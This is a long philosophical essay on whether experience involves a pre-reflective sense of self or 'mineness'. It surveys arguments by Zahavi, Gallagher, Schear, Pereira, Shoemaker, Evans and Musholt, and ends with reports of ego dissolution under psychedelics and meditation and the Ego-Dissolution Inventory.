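Zahavi and Gallagher's man counting cigarettes can say at once that he is counting, and they think this is because he was aware of counting all along. Schear (2009), in *Experience and self-consciousness*, calls this the "interview argument" and tests it with a different question. Suppose someone interrupts a reader to ask whether the world is more than five minutes old, and she says "Of course it is" without hesitating. Her quick answer shows that she knew this, but nobody would conclude that the age of the world had been faintly present in her experience while she read.

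The comparison is imperfect because the reader has believed for years that the world is old, while her foot has hurt for only a few seconds, so she needs some way of keeping track of what is happening to her. But people keep track of many things that they don't constantly experience. A traveller on a long tour can say at once which town she is in, even though she was in a different one yesterday.

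Schear's own explanation is that anyone who can think "I" can always think about her present experience as hers, but only sometimes does. When the question comes, she uses this ability, and her experience changes. Supposing that she was already aware of herself is like supposing that a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever somebody opens the door. Schear doesn't conclude that her reading was impersonal until then, since she could have claimed it as her own.

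Howell and Thompson similarly suggest that creatures with the right concepts might simply be able to ascribe their experiences to themselves. They compare this with time. A person who introspects knows that her experience is happening *now*, but it doesn't follow that the experience has a special feeling of nowness.

A defender will ask what puts her in this position. Schear answers that calling mineness intrinsic to experience explains no more than calling it intrinsic to the ability to think "I". That is a fair answer about her use of the word "I". But she also reports that she is in *pain*, and the natural explanation of how she knows this is that she felt it. Schear's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that she was already aware of herself than against the claim that she was already aware of the pain.

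He also admits that many people he has asked still find the interview argument convincing, and that he sometimes does too.

### Where a sense of "mine" might come from

Howell and Thompson say that a felt "me-ness" would have to contribute to what the experience is like and in some way present or refer to the self. They agree with Zahavi that seeing an apple and remembering a lemon have something in common, since the same person has both experiences. But her liver's activity is also hers, and it doesn't feel like anything.

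Finding a common feeling wouldn't be enough either. A faint hum that accompanied everything she experienced would meet the first condition, but something would still have to make it a sense of *me* rather than, say, a sense of *now*. Zahavi can answer that for-me-ness is a way of appearing, not an ingredient like a hum. He would then have to explain why this way of appearing involves a self, a point on which Guillot also pressed him.

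Howell and Thompson suggest that reflection produces the sense of mineness. People have deeply held beliefs about experiences, for instance that each must belong to somebody and that no two people can share one. When they reflect, they apply these beliefs and regard the experiences they find as their own. Like Sartre, Howell and Thompson think people then mistake this sense of mineness for something that was there before they reflected.

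Howell and Thompson think that reflection can start from what is already present in ordinary experience. People can usually act on what they feel, and what they feel matters to them. They perceive the world from where they are, and they see things they can do in it. They are also faintly aware of their bodies nearly all the time, such as their crossed legs, their heartbeat, or their tongue against their teeth. Howell and Thompson call this bodily awareness "a constant sort of self-awareness".

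This concedes a good deal, because if the woman is constantly aware of her body without attention or concepts, and being aware of her body is a way of being aware of herself, then she has immediate, egological self-awareness after all. Howell and Thompson have good reasons to doubt that every experience includes a separate, primitive feeling of "me", but they haven't shown that ordinary experience contains no awareness of the subject.

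### Pereira's egocentric registration

A more thorough attempt to do without felt mineness comes from Roberto Sá Pereira (2026), a philosopher in Rio de Janeiro, in *For-me-ness: a critical assessment of the phenomenal mineness thesis*. He thinks that its defenders run together three ideas:

- Experience has a perspective. The woman sees her book from where she is sitting, and she feels the pain in a particular foot.
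- People ascribe experiences to themselves. They say "I am in pain", and they remember and plan accordingly.
- Every experience has a primitive feeling of being mine, which is there before anyone reflects.

Pereira accepts the first two and argues that the third is appealing because of them. He doesn't dispute that each person has access that others lack to her own experiences.

His alternative is *egocentric registration*. The brain encodes where things are in relation to the eyes, head, limbs and body, and predicts what a movement will feel like. None of this has to be conscious. When the woman reaches for her cup, her brain has to register that the cup is to the left of her hand, but she doesn't have to experience the hand as hers. She has a sense of ownership only if this information enters a lasting model of herself, which she uses to remember, deliberate and report.

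His main argument has nine premises, which come down to the following steps.

1. Every conscious experience has a single point of view and belongs to someone in a minimal sense.
2. Non-conscious, body-centred registration is enough to explain this point of view and how it guides action.
3. Such registration doesn't represent a lasting subject or a feeling of mineness.
4. People also treat some of their states as their own, in memory and reasoning. This requires integrating the registered information into a self-model.
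5. The sense of ownership varies with whether this integration takes place.
6. A primitive feeling of mineness wouldn't explain the variation and adds nothing else.
7. So there is no reason to believe in it.

Blindsight poses a problem for the second step. A patient who points correctly at a light he says he can't see must have registered its position in relation to his body, yet the light doesn't appear to him. So registration can explain why a conscious experience has one perspective rather than another, but it can't explain why anything appears to anyone. Pereira might say this is a question about consciousness, not ownership. Zahavi and Kriegel would answer that for-me-ness is part of consciousness.

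Pereira treats pain in a similar way. After an amputation, a person may feel a crushing pain in the missing hand, and during a heart attack the pain may seem to be in the left arm. He concludes that pains represent the condition of the body, since they can misrepresent it. In his view, they feel so personal because they belong to a system that protects the body and prompts immediate action. But a pain that represents the body could also involve an awareness of itself, as Kriegel thinks it does.

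### The musician who wasn't there

Pereira's test case is absorbed activity. He cites musicians and climbers who say it was as if they weren't there and only the playing or climbing remained. Drivers report that the car seemed to drive itself. Readers find they have turned several pages without taking anything in, though this example differs because their minds were not on the book.

Both sides agree that an absorbed musician isn't thinking about herself. Zahavi adds that she is still tacitly aware of her playing as hers. Pereira asks what she could say that would count as evidence against this thesis. If she says that she felt herself playing, her report fits it. If she says that she had vanished, Zahavi can reply that only her explicit self-awareness had vanished. Zahavi has also dismissed the comparison with the refrigerator light because it treats self-awareness as awareness of an object.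 Pereira thinks this leaves no description of experience that could count against the thesis.

He objects that the thesis fits every possible report, and he finds the same pattern in discussions of pain, infancy, autism and depersonalisation. He asks only that a theory be open to revision when the evidence goes against it, not that a single experiment settle the matter. He thinks a theory that isn't open to revision can offer an interpretation of experience but can't explain anything.

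He doesn't claim that the musician's experience lacks mineness, because he accepts that her report fits his account equally well. On that account, practised routines and body-centred registration guide her fingers while the music fills her consciousness. Afterwards she draws on memory and her self-model to say "I was completely absorbed".

He does offer some indirect evidence. Imaging studies have found that deeply engaged people show less activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, areas associated with thinking about oneself. But this suggests only that absorbed people reflect on themselves less, which Zahavi has always said.

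Schear proposes a way to give the idea of tacit self-awareness more content. In his example, a tired reader late in the evening is still following the story, but the words have begun to tremble and she has to reread some of them. Her attention is on the characters, but she is now dimly aware of herself as reading, unlike a reader absorbed in the story. Schear draws a similar contrast between dancing self-consciously at a school dance and dancing easily with a familiar partner. In both pairs, the self-conscious case stands out because the other lacks this awareness. This contrast is the clearest description of background self-awareness that either side has given, but Zahavi can't use it, because he holds that the absorbed reader has such awareness too.

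### Gallagher's defence

In *Self-defense*, Gallagher (2017) argues that critics of the sense of ownership often look for the wrong thing. Bermúdez, for example, holds that people feel their bodies as bounded and connected, and judge their bodies to be their own, but have no further feeling of ownership. Gallagher agrees that there is no *further* feeling. When a lift descends, a passenger feels an upward movement in her stomach. Gallagher thinks that even if she is attending to the lift, she feels this as happening to her, without having to judge whose stomach it is.

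Dainton argues that if we took away all of a person's perceptions, thoughts, moods and bodily sensations, no feeling of mineness would be left over. He thinks that these experiences jointly produce the ordinary sense of self. Gallagher replies that mineness was never supposed to be left over, because it is intrinsic to the experiences. This is a good reply to the subtraction argument, since removing every brick from a wall also leaves no height behind, even though the wall had one.

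We can measure a wall's height, but Gallagher has to explain how we know that experiences have mineness. Michele Di Francesco and his colleagues cite meditative trance and top-level sport as experiences without it. Gallagher answers that it isn't clear how anyone could report being in a trance without having been aware of it at the time. This is close to the interview argument, so Schear's objection applies again. It also makes Pereira's complaint more pressing, because any report that self-awareness was absent would now count as evidence that it was present. Gallagher has a better answer about sport, citing studies in which athletes, dancers and musicians in such states still seem to have some pre-reflective awareness of themselves.

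### Conscious states that nobody is aware of

A second reply better explains the defenders' confidence. If the woman were wholly unaware of her pain, it would be hard to say how the pain differed from an unconscious state. Zahavi, quoted by Gallagher, writes that "any experience that lacks self-awareness is non-conscious". Rosenthal starts from much the same principle but draws a different conclusion.

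The American philosopher Fred Dretske rejected the principle. He held that a conscious state is one that makes a person aware of something, and that she needn't also be aware of the state. A sceptic can therefore explain how blindsight differs from ordinary sight without appealing to awareness of seeing. A sighted person is aware of the lemon in front of her, and a blindsighted patient isn't. Howell and Thompson add that "aware of" can be misleading. Although it would be odd to say that someone has a conscious pain but isn't conscious of feeling it, this needn't imply a separate awareness of the feeling, just as someone who "yells a yell" yells only once.

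Dretske's answer works well for lemons but is less convincing for pain, particularly pain in a missing hand, where there is no damaged hand to be aware of. A sceptic can say that the person merely seems to be aware of a damaged hand, but most people would say that she is aware of the pain.

If Zahavi's principle is a claim about what being conscious consists in, it answers part of Pereira's charge. No patient's report could refute the claim that all pains are felt, yet nobody counts that against it. But the same answer prevents the defenders from using reports of absorption or illness as evidence *for* mineness. They have to rely on arguments about consciousness, and the argument from blindsight isn't decisive. Even if it succeeded, it would show only that the woman is aware of her pain, not that she is aware of it as hers.

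Pereira's own theory is open to a version of his charge. He predicts that people feel ownership of an experience when information about it enters their self-model. If the only evidence that this has happened is that they describe the experience as their own, his theory will also fit whatever they say. He needs a separate measure, perhaps from memory or brain activity, and would have to specify in advance which results would count against the theory.

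Gallagher's version of the thesis is easier to test than Zahavi's. He accepts that the sense of ownership may be missing in some disorders, and infers that it is present in everyday experience but not essential to all experience. This is hard to reconcile with his other statements. He says that ownership is nothing more than pre-reflective self-awareness, and he and Zahavi write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this awareness is present in every experience. If he keeps the concession, a patient who says that a thought isn't hers may be describing an experience without a sense of ownership, and her report can count as evidence.

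## Does the thought "I" depend on a prior awareness of oneself?

Descriptions of absorbed reading and playing have not settled whether immediate self-awareness exists. Many of its defenders argue instead that nobody could come to have a thought such as "I am in pain" by turning her attention on herself unless she was already aware of herself in some simpler way. If they are right, immediate self-awareness must exist whether or not anyone can find it by introspection.

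The argument goes back to Fichte. As the Heidelberg School reads him, he complained in the 1790s that Descartes, Locke and even Kant had treated self-consciousness as reflection, in which the self takes itself as an object. Henrich revived the complaint in the 1960s. Writers often conflate its two arguments, a regress argument about how a *state* becomes conscious and a circularity argument about how a person recognises *herself*.

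### The regress

Suppose that the woman's cramp is conscious only because she has a second mental state directed at it. The regress then goes as follows.

1. A state is conscious only if the person in it is aware of it.
2. A person becomes aware of one of her states only through another state.
3. A state that isn't conscious can't make her aware of anything in the way that consciousness requires.
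4. So the second state must be conscious too, which takes a third state, and so on without end.
5. Nobody has an endless series of such states, so some states must involve an awareness of themselves.

Rosenthal accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, because on his theory the series normally stops at an unconscious thought. Fichte believed that an unconscious state at the top would leave everything below it unconscious. Zahavi similarly asks why an unconscious state should become conscious by being the object of another unconscious state, since a stone doesn't become conscious when somebody thinks about it.

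Rosenthal can answer that a stone isn't a state of anybody, and that a conscious pain is simply one that the person is aware of being in. Two things can also do together what neither can do alone, like the blades of a pair of scissors. Zahavi's question is a reason to doubt that a thought could make a pain hurt, but the third step assumes that Rosenthal is wrong, so it can't refute him. Gennaro goes further in *The 'of' of Intentionality and the 'of' of Acquaintance*, arguing that a higher-order theory best accounts for many features of pre-reflective awareness.

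More importantly for this question, even if the regress argument succeeded, it would show only that the cramp involves an awareness of the cramp. It wouldn't show that the woman is aware of herself or explain how she comes to think "I".

### The circle

Suppose Mach, still on the omnibus, suspects that he is looking into a mirror. He raises his hand, and the shabby schoolmaster raises his. To conclude that he is the schoolmaster, Mach has to know that he himself has just raised a hand. He can't learn this from the mirror, which shows only that the schoolmaster did.

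The circle applies the same reasoning to reflection.

1. To learn by reflection that she is in pain, a person must recognise whoever she finds in pain as herself.
2. To recognise someone as herself, she must already know something about herself that she can compare with what she finds.
3. If she got that knowledge by recognising someone as herself, she needed still earlier knowledge, and so on.
4. So she has some knowledge of herself that doesn't come from recognising anyone as herself.
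5. That knowledge is, or rests on, immediate self-awareness.

Konrad Cramer, another member of the Heidelberg School, concluded that a theory of reflection "needs to presuppose the knowledge that it wants to explain".

Zahavi sometimes says that for the cramp to appear as the woman's own, the state of reflecting would have to recognise itself in the cramp. This makes the problem look harder than it is. States don't recognise anything, so the woman would have to do the recognising. And since the cramp and the reflection are two different states, as Zahavi points out, she could recognise at most that both belong to the same person.

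Tugendhat denies that there is anything to recognise. In "I know that I am in pain", both occurrences of "I" refer to the speaker, and he thinks this is no more mysterious than A = A. Zahavi answers that the main task is to explain why our experiences appear to us first-personally, not why the knower and the known are identical. But the circularity argument was about that identity. If Tugendhat can explain the identity without immediate self-awareness, Zahavi needs another reason to believe that experiences appear to us first-personally.

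Tugendhat's answer is incomplete. Both uses of "I" trivially refer to the same person, but Mach and the schoolmaster were also the same person, and this didn't help Mach recognize himself. Tugendhat still has to explain what the woman has that Mach lacked.

### Shoemaker's tree

Shoemaker's *Self-Knowledge and Self-Identity* (1963) approaches the problem through an ordinary case of seeing. To find out whether Jones sees a tree, another person has to observe Jones as well as the tree, for instance by checking that his eyes are open and turned towards it. Jones himself seems to need to observe only the tree. Yet when he says "I see a tree", he apparently reports the same fact about himself and the tree. It is puzzling how he could know this by observing only one of them.

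Bertrand Russell once thought that Jones must be observing both the tree and himself. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, he wrote that when he is acquainted with his seeing the sun, he is acquainted with two things: something that represents the sun to him, and whatever sees that representation. On this view, Jones says "I see a tree" because he observes a self that is seeing one.

Shoemaker asks how Jones would know that this self is *his*. Jones might reply that he can directly observe only his own self. That helps only if he knows that *he* is the one observing it. According to the theory, he would learn this by observing himself observe it. But then he would find only a self that observes itself, and he would still have to know that this self is Jones, or rather that it is himself.

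Jones might recognise the self by its properties. If he merely happens to have these properties, he must have discovered that he has them, and to do so he must already have had another way of picking himself out. If they are properties that make a self *his*, no other self could have them. Shoemaker thinks that only certain relations to a particular thing are like this. For example, many people can be mothers, but only one person can be the mother of John Kennedy. Jones would then have to identify the particular thing, and the same question would arise about that thing.

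A defender of Russell might say that "I" means "this self". Nobody asks how a speaker knows he has applied "this" to the right thing, so it would make no sense to ask how Jones knows which self is his. But this reply seems to defeat the theory's purpose, because if Jones never has to recognise the self as his own, it is unclear why he has to observe one to say "I".

Howell (2006), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Reference*, finds the same difficulty in explaining the knowledge that Descartes expressed in the cogito. As Hume noticed, people don't seem to be acquainted with a self. Having a description of oneself is also neither necessary nor sufficient for thinking "I", as Castañeda's soldier with no memory illustrates.

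Shoemaker holds that some self-knowledge involves no identification. In Brinck's summary in *Self-identification and self-reference*, a speaker who says "I feel pain" hasn't first found somebody in pain and then taken that person to be himself. In a later passage that Zahavi quotes, Shoemaker calls self-awareness an "awareness of facts unmediated by awareness of objects".

This supports the fourth step of the circle, that some self-knowledge doesn't come from recognising anyone, but it doesn't support the fifth. Immediate self-awareness involves no concepts, whereas awareness of the *fact* that one is in pain would ordinarily be knowledge that one could express as "I am in pain". So the knowledge at the bottom of the series might itself be a self-attribution. The woman could know straight away that she is in pain, without recognising anyone or having any earlier awareness of herself. Fichte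 and Shoemaker show that not all self-knowledge can come from recognising an object, but Zahavi also needs the claim that the rest must come from something more basic than thought.

### A rule for "I"

One way to avoid that further claim is to explain "I" by a rule. David Kaplan, an American philosopher of language, held that "I" refers to whoever produces it, so Jones can't pick out the wrong person, and he needn't pick anyone out at all. Some uses seem to be exceptions, as when someone leaves a note saying "I am not here now" on the door of a colleague who is ill, or a driver at a petrol station points to her car and says "I'm empty". These cases involve spoken or written words, and they cause less trouble for a similar rule about thoughts, that an "I"-thought is about whoever thinks it.

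Kaplan's rule that "I" refers to whoever uses it explains little about first-person thought. Anscombe imagines people who each have "A" on their wrists and use "A" to refer to themselves. Their use of "A" follows the rule, but they may find out what "A" is doing only by checking wrists, and so never think of themselves as themselves.

Many philosophers reply that Kaplan's rule was only meant to determine whom "I" refers to. Garret (1994) gives this reply in *Anscombe and the First Person*. He calls the rule an indispensable part of the story but accepts that it doesn't explain why judgements with "I" express self-consciousness. This seems right, but it leaves open what else is necessary.

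The "A"-users in the example could have immediate self-awareness, though a defender of it will say that this is exactly what they lack. One of them might have a cramp that hurts as much as the woman's, along with whatever self-awareness a cramp involves, and she might even rub her foot. But if she used "A" only for the person whose wrist she had checked, she still wouldn't be thinking "I am in pain." She lacks a connection between the pain and the word that would lead her to say "A is in pain" when she feels a cramp, without looking at anyone's wrist. Immediate self-awareness doesn't provide that connection by itself.

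Anscombe drew the more radical conclusion that "I" isn't a referring expression. She imagined someone with amnesia, under anaesthetic, in a sensory deprivation tank. Like Avicenna's flying man, this person perceives nothing that could be himself, yet he can wonder "How did I get into this mess?" So "I" can't mean "this person", because "this" requires something present to point to. Anscombe thought that only an immaterial soul could always be present in this way, and she didn't believe in immaterial souls.

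### "I" and "here"

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher whose *The Varieties of Reference* appeared in 1982, answered Anscombe by comparing "I" with "here" rather than "this". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought* illustrates his idea with a weasel. A man who believes there is a weasel in the Wild Wood will do nothing about it unless he also thinks the Wild Wood is *here*. If he sees a weasel in front of him, he thinks "there is a weasel here" straight away, without first finding a place with a weasel in it and then working out that he is there.

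Evans thought "I" works in the same way. A person's "I"-thoughts respond directly to information she gets through certain channels, such as introspection and the felt position of her limbs, and they directly affect what she does. When she has a headache, she is disposed to think "I have a headache" without asking whose it is. Such a thought is *identification-free*, because it doesn't rest on knowing that a certain person has a headache and that she is that person. The man in the tank can think "I" because he still has these dispositions, even though no information is coming in. A traveller in a pitch-dark tunnel can think "here" for the same reason.

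This provides what the "A"-users lack, and it avoids the circle, which starts from the assumption that someone who reflects finds a person in pain and has to recognise her. On Evans's account, the woman doesn't have to recognise anyone, provided that introspection informs her only about herself and she is disposed to use the information in the right way. She doesn't have to know that introspection informs her only about herself.

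Evans also thought that someone who thinks "I" must understand that she is one object among many in a world that doesn't depend on her, so he doesn't reduce "I" to such dispositions. This demanding condition is another reason to doubt that awareness of a cramp could be enough. He also accepted that if someone's introspective information came from one person and her bodily information from another, her "I"-thoughts might refer to nobody, though everything would seem normal to her. It is hard to believe that she could think "I have a headache" without thinking about anyone. Philosophers who believe in immediate self-awareness will say that she is aware of herself however her body is wired, but they would then have to say which of the two people she is aware of.

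They have a better objection. When the woman learns of a cramp through introspection, she feels it, which is different from reading a gauge. Evans explains why she needn't identify herself, but he takes for granted that she is somehow aware of the pain. The objection is fair, and it shows that "I am in pain", as people ordinarily come to think it, depends on a conscious experience. It doesn't show that the experience already includes an awareness of her, and it doesn't apply to every "I"-thought. Nothing in the comparison with "here" seems to require that all the information be conscious, so the comparison doesn't rule out a creature that feels nothing and still thinks of itself as "I".

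### The self-blind person

Shoemaker later asked whether someone could think "I" without the usual access to her own mind. He called such a person *self-blind*. She is as intelligent and rational as anyone else and has the concepts of belief and pain, but she can't introspect. She learns what she believes the way others learn it, by observing what she says and does. If introspection were a kind of inner perception, the idea of a self-blind person should be as coherent as the idea of an intelligent person who can't see.

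Shoemaker argued that the idea of self-blindness is incoherent, at least for beliefs. Suppose that George is self-blind. Being rational, he will see that something is wrong with saying "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining", although both halves could be true (Moore's paradox). So he will learn to answer "Do you believe that it's raining?" as he would answer "Is it raining?", without having to watch himself first. Shoemaker, quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), says that such a person's behaviour will provide "the best possible evidence that she is aware of her own beliefs", and concludes that she isn't self-blind after all.

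*Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) objects that this confuses introspective awareness with self-knowledge. George may well know what he believes, but it doesn't follow that he knows it by introspection. Parrott (2017), in *Self-blindness and self-knowledge*, argues that even if nobody could be self-blind, a person's beliefs and her knowledge of them might still be distinct, and some feature of rational thinking might explain why they occur together.

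Even if Shoemaker is right, his argument gives little support to the view that immediate self-awareness comes first. George becomes aware of his beliefs *because* he is rational and already has the concepts of belief and of himself, so this awareness would come with the ability to think "I believe that it's raining", not before it. Rödl, who thinks that a rational creature's belief and her knowledge of it are one state, could welcome the argument more easily than Zahavi could.

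George is also the wrong test case for sensations. A belief that it's raining needn't feel like anything, and even if he had to look at his own behaviour to learn what he believes, his cramp might hurt as much as anybody's. A closer test would be someone who feels pain and understands what pain is, but can never tell from the inside that she is in pain. There seem to be no clear clinical cases of this. Their absence suggests a close tie between feeling pain and being able to report it, but doesn't show whether the tie depends on an awareness of oneself.

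### From the pain to the thought

Those who believe in immediate self-awareness must also explain how it leads to "I"-thoughts. Zahavi criticises the Heidelberg School for neglecting this question. If immediate awareness is simple and involves no relation between subject and object, it is hard to see how it could turn into reflection, in which a person stands back from her experience and examines it.

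Part of the difficulty may come from treating reflection as a single step. Giustina, in *Varieties of Self-Apprehension*, points out that reflection usually combines attending to an experience with describing it, but that people can attend without describing. Someone who unknowingly tastes whisky for the first time can concentrate on the taste without knowing how to classify it. Some meditators attend to familiar experiences and deliberately avoid classifying them. Giustina calls this *primitive introspection*. It differs from immediate self-awareness because it requires attention, and from self-attribution because it requires no concepts.

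She supports it with an argument that resembles the circle. If people could introspect an experience only by applying a concept to it, they could not get that concept from introspection, because they would already need to have it. Most of our concepts of particular kinds of experience would then be innate, which is hard to believe. Giustina also answers the worry that attending to an experience distorts it. She says that attending to a pain may make it slightly more intense or vivid, but never turns it into a different kind of experience, such as the sound of a saxophone.

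This makes it easier to see how the woman gets from the cramp to the concept of *pain*. She has a sensation at the edge of her attention, attends to it, and then classifies it. But these steps don't lead to "I". A person can concentrate on the taste of whisky as hard as she likes without finding a taster, as Hume would have predicted.

The American philosopher Terence Horgan holds that before reflection people are already acquainted with their experiences *and with themselves*, without mentally representing either. In one important kind of reflection they do represent both, and the earlier acquaintance makes its own contribution to these representations, which he calls *direct self-presentation*. As a rough comparison, someone can describe a wall's colour in words, or she can hold up a paint card and say "the wall is this colour", so that the colour on the card helps specify what she means.

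This is attractive as an account of thoughts about pain, because the woman does seem to think about her cramp partly by feeling it. But it raises Shoemaker's question again when applied to the self. If she is acquainted with something that is in fact herself, she still needs to think of it *as* herself. Horgan could reply that she doesn't have to recognise it, since she can be acquainted in this way only with herself. That may be true, but Evans said the same about introspection and didn't need any acquaintance with a self. If the fact that she can be aware only of herself in this way explains how she thinks of herself as herself, it is less clear what the acquaintance adds.

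### Musholt's implicit self

The German philosopher Kristina Musholt tries to explain the step to "I" without treating the self as part of what people experience. In *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, she agrees with Bermúdez that perception carries information about the perceiver, such as whether an apple is within reach, but denies that it represents this information as being *about the perceiver*. People always see from where they are, so their visual systems don't need to represent them explicitly. The self is implicit in the way a person perceives (the *mode*) and absent from the content. Musholt suggests that this is what phenomenologists mean, or ought to mean, by pre-reflective self-awareness. She describes the content of such experience as a kind of *knowledge-how*, an ability to deal with one's surroundings. For example, a baby knows how to reach for a toy before it can think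 about who is reaching.

Musholt (2012), in *Self-consciousness and intersubjectivity*, explains how the implicit self becomes explicit. When someone looks at a red lamp, she may represent only the lamp. She may also represent that she is *seeing* it and not imagining it. Finally, she may represent who is seeing it. According to Musholt, she has a use for this last piece of information only when she has somebody to contrast herself with. Suppose that a box blocks your view of a book that I can see. Once I realise this, it makes sense for me to think that *I* can see the book, because you can't. Musholt concludes that children learn to think about themselves and about other minds together. In her 2015 book, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thinking about Oneself* reports, she gives rough ages:

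- At birth, babies don't yet distinguish themselves from others.
- From nine to twelve months, they do so implicitly.
- From fourteen to eighteen months, they do so explicitly.
- From about four years, they have concepts of themselves and others.

According to the review, the start of this timetable is hard to reconcile with the finding that newborns turned more often towards a stranger's touch than towards their own. The review adds that Musholt could have called the implicit information a primitive kind of self-consciousness. Her conclusion would then be that only a sophisticated kind depends on other people. The choice is partly a matter of words, but if the self is only implicit in perception, as a thermometer's location is in its reading, it is doubtful that perceiving makes one *aware* of oneself.

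A more serious worry is that the circularity may return. To contrast what I see with what you see, I seem to need to know already which view is mine. Musholt replies that making the implicit self explicit requires no judgement of identity. She can defend this by saying that the child sees a book, as she always has, and learns that someone else doesn't see it, so she never has to wonder which of two views is hers. The view she already had becomes "mine" by default, and the other person's is the only view she has to assign to anyone. This seems to be the most promising account of the step, although it relies on Evans's idea that the word for the default view must connect directly with what the child perceives and does.

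Musholt thinks her account also explains why judgements such as "I can reach the apple" are immune to error through misidentification. On her account, the experience behind such a judgement doesn't represent anyone, so it can't represent the wrong person. In a discussion below her essay, she admits she isn't sure she can show that Bermúdez's rival view couldn't explain immunity too. She also accepts that judgements about one's own body are immune only because of how things actually are, since in some other possible world a person might receive signals from someone else's limbs.

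### Awareness of whom, or of what?

Only an awareness of the *subject* seems able to stop the circle. Mach needed to know something about himself, and an anonymous awareness of seeing a schoolmaster wouldn't have told him who the schoolmaster was. The circle might therefore seem to favour Avicenna and Horgan over Sartre, but Henrich used it to support a consciousness with no ego. He feared that if consciousness were aware of an ego, that ego would be one more object that somebody would have to recognise.

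Both sides have a point, and together they raise a problem for the argument. Strawson's sea snail is aware of itself but not *as* itself, so its awareness could be real and still give it nothing to recognise itself by. If immediate self-awareness is this limited, it can't supply the knowledge that the circle requires, even though it is awareness of the right individual. If it instead presents the woman to herself as herself, it would supply that knowledge. But then it already has the feature that makes "I"-thoughts puzzling, and the argument assumes that a person is aware of herself as herself from the start without explaining how she can be.

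Fichte might accept this and say that being aware of oneself as oneself is basic. The circle doesn't refute him, but it doesn't prove him right either, because Evans and Musholt offer a way for "I"-thoughts to be about their thinker, as herself, without this basic awareness. The circle does rule out Russell's picture, on which people look inward, find a self and learn that it is theirs.

The evidence supports a more modest kind of dependence for "I am in pain". The woman's thought normally depends on her feeling the cramp, so if feeling a cramp involves being aware of it, her thought depends on an immediate awareness of the experience. The "I" in her thought needs something else, which she may have got from the way introspection connects with action and from learning that other people have points of view. Egological and non-egological philosophers can both accept this, but an egological philosopher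 would need another argument to show that the woman was aware of herself before she put the book down.

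## Does experience continue when the sense of self disappears?

Some people say they stayed conscious while every sense of themselves disappeared. If that can happen, egological views are wrong about at least some experiences, because they imply that a person is aware of herself whenever she feels anything. Most of the evidence comes from people who have taken psychedelic drugs or meditate. They don't all mean the same thing by "self", so it takes care to work out what they lost.

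### White light, terror and silence

The American psychiatrist Rick Strassman injected volunteers with DMT, a strong, short-acting psychedelic. One of them saw a bright yellow-white light and felt that he had become part of it. *Being for no-one* (Letheby, 2020) quotes him describing himself as "devoid of self, of thought, of time, of space". Such a total loss is fairly rare with DMT but more typical of a related drug, 5-MeO-DMT. One user reported that all thoughts stopped and all the senses shut off, so that there wasn't even blackness to see, yet described "a state of infinite bliss". The writer Michael Pollan had a worse experience. His "I" was "blasted to a confetti cloud by an explosive force", but the terror remained, as did the question of whether this was what death feels like, "though there was no longer a thinker to have it".

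Meditators tend to describe something calmer. One meditator, in a report that Coseru takes from a 2024 book by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, says that the distinction between self and world disappeared and that "I had become the unfolding of that experience". An injury can apparently have a similar effect. After a car accident, the psychiatrist Philip Sullivan remembered something he hesitated to call awareness, because it had "no I as its subject and no content as its object".

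These people come closer to Avicenna's flying man than anyone floating in a dark, silent tank. The user who lost every sense even forgot what seeing was. Avicenna expected someone in this position to have no doubt that he exists. Some of the reports seem to contradict him, though he could reply, as he did about sleepers, that these people were aware of themselves but forgot it.

### What "losing the self" can mean

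A person who says that her self dissolved may mean that she stopped thinking about herself. Nobody disputes that this happens, for example when people are absorbed in a novel. She may instead mean that she no longer felt her body or seemed to be anywhere in particular. Or she may mean that she lost all immediate self-awareness, so that nothing in her experience made her aware of herself, or even of the experience.

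In *Self in Mind*, Millière (2019) distinguishes three ways of being conscious of oneself as oneself: thinking about oneself, feeling sensations in one's own body, and perceiving the world from where one seems to be. He argues that the third is the most widespread in ordinary life, but that consciousness doesn't require any of them. People can lose some of them separately. A climber may stop thinking about herself while still feeling her fingers, and a patient whose legs are numb from a spinal anaesthetic may still think about herself.

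Someone who lost her thoughts about herself, the feeling of having a body and her sense of location would find the change drastic, but she might still have immediate self-awareness. Zahavi could say that if she feels bliss, it appears to her in a way it appears to nobody else. Sartre would not be surprised if she found no "I" in the experience, since he thinks there is none even when someone runs for a streetcar, but he would insist that her bliss was aware of itself.

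### The Ego-Dissolution Inventory

*Ego-Dissolution and Psychedelics* (Nour, Evans and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Ego-Dissolution Inventory to measure such experiences. People rate eight statements, including "I lost all sense of ego", "I felt at one with the universe" and "I felt far less absorbed by my own issues and concerns", from 0 ("No, not more than usually") to 100 ("Yes, entirely or completely"). In an anonymous online survey, 691 people rated 1,828 past experiences: 1,043 with psychedelics, 377 with cocaine and 408 with alcohol. They also rated eight statements about feeling unusually confident or important, such as "My ego felt inflated".

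Larger doses of psychedelics went with higher ego-dissolution scores, with a correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.12 for cocaine and roughly zero for alcohol. As experiences became more intense, scores rose about five times as steeply for psychedelics as for the other two drugs. Using only the ratings for ego dissolution and ego inflation, a computer program could distinguish typical psychedelic experiences from cocaine experiences 90 per cent of the time, and from alcohol experiences 85 per cent of the time. Psychedelics seem to affect the sense of self in a way that cocaine and alcohol don't, although the sample wasn't representative. Nour and colleagues advertised partly in online groups for people interested in psychedelics, and many respondents were recalling experiences from more than a year earlier.

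It isn't entirely clear what scores on the Ego-Dissolution Inventory measure. The inventory averages ratings of "I lost all sense of ego" with ratings of statements about worrying less about one's own problems and feeling at one with the universe. Worrying less is a change in thoughts about oneself, and feeling at one with the universe isn't obviously a loss of anything. None of the statements mentions the body, location or awareness of one's experience.

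Nour and colleagues combined the statements because people who agreed strongly with one tended to agree with the others. The team suggested that losing the self and feeling unity may be inseparable, but later results cast doubt on this. In a test of a German version, described in *Phenomenological assessment of psychedelics induced experiences*, only five of the eight statements grouped together as a measure of ego dissolution. Lynn, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale*, gave 527 students a different questionnaire, about everyday life, and found that answers about ego loss and answers about unity formed two separate groups.

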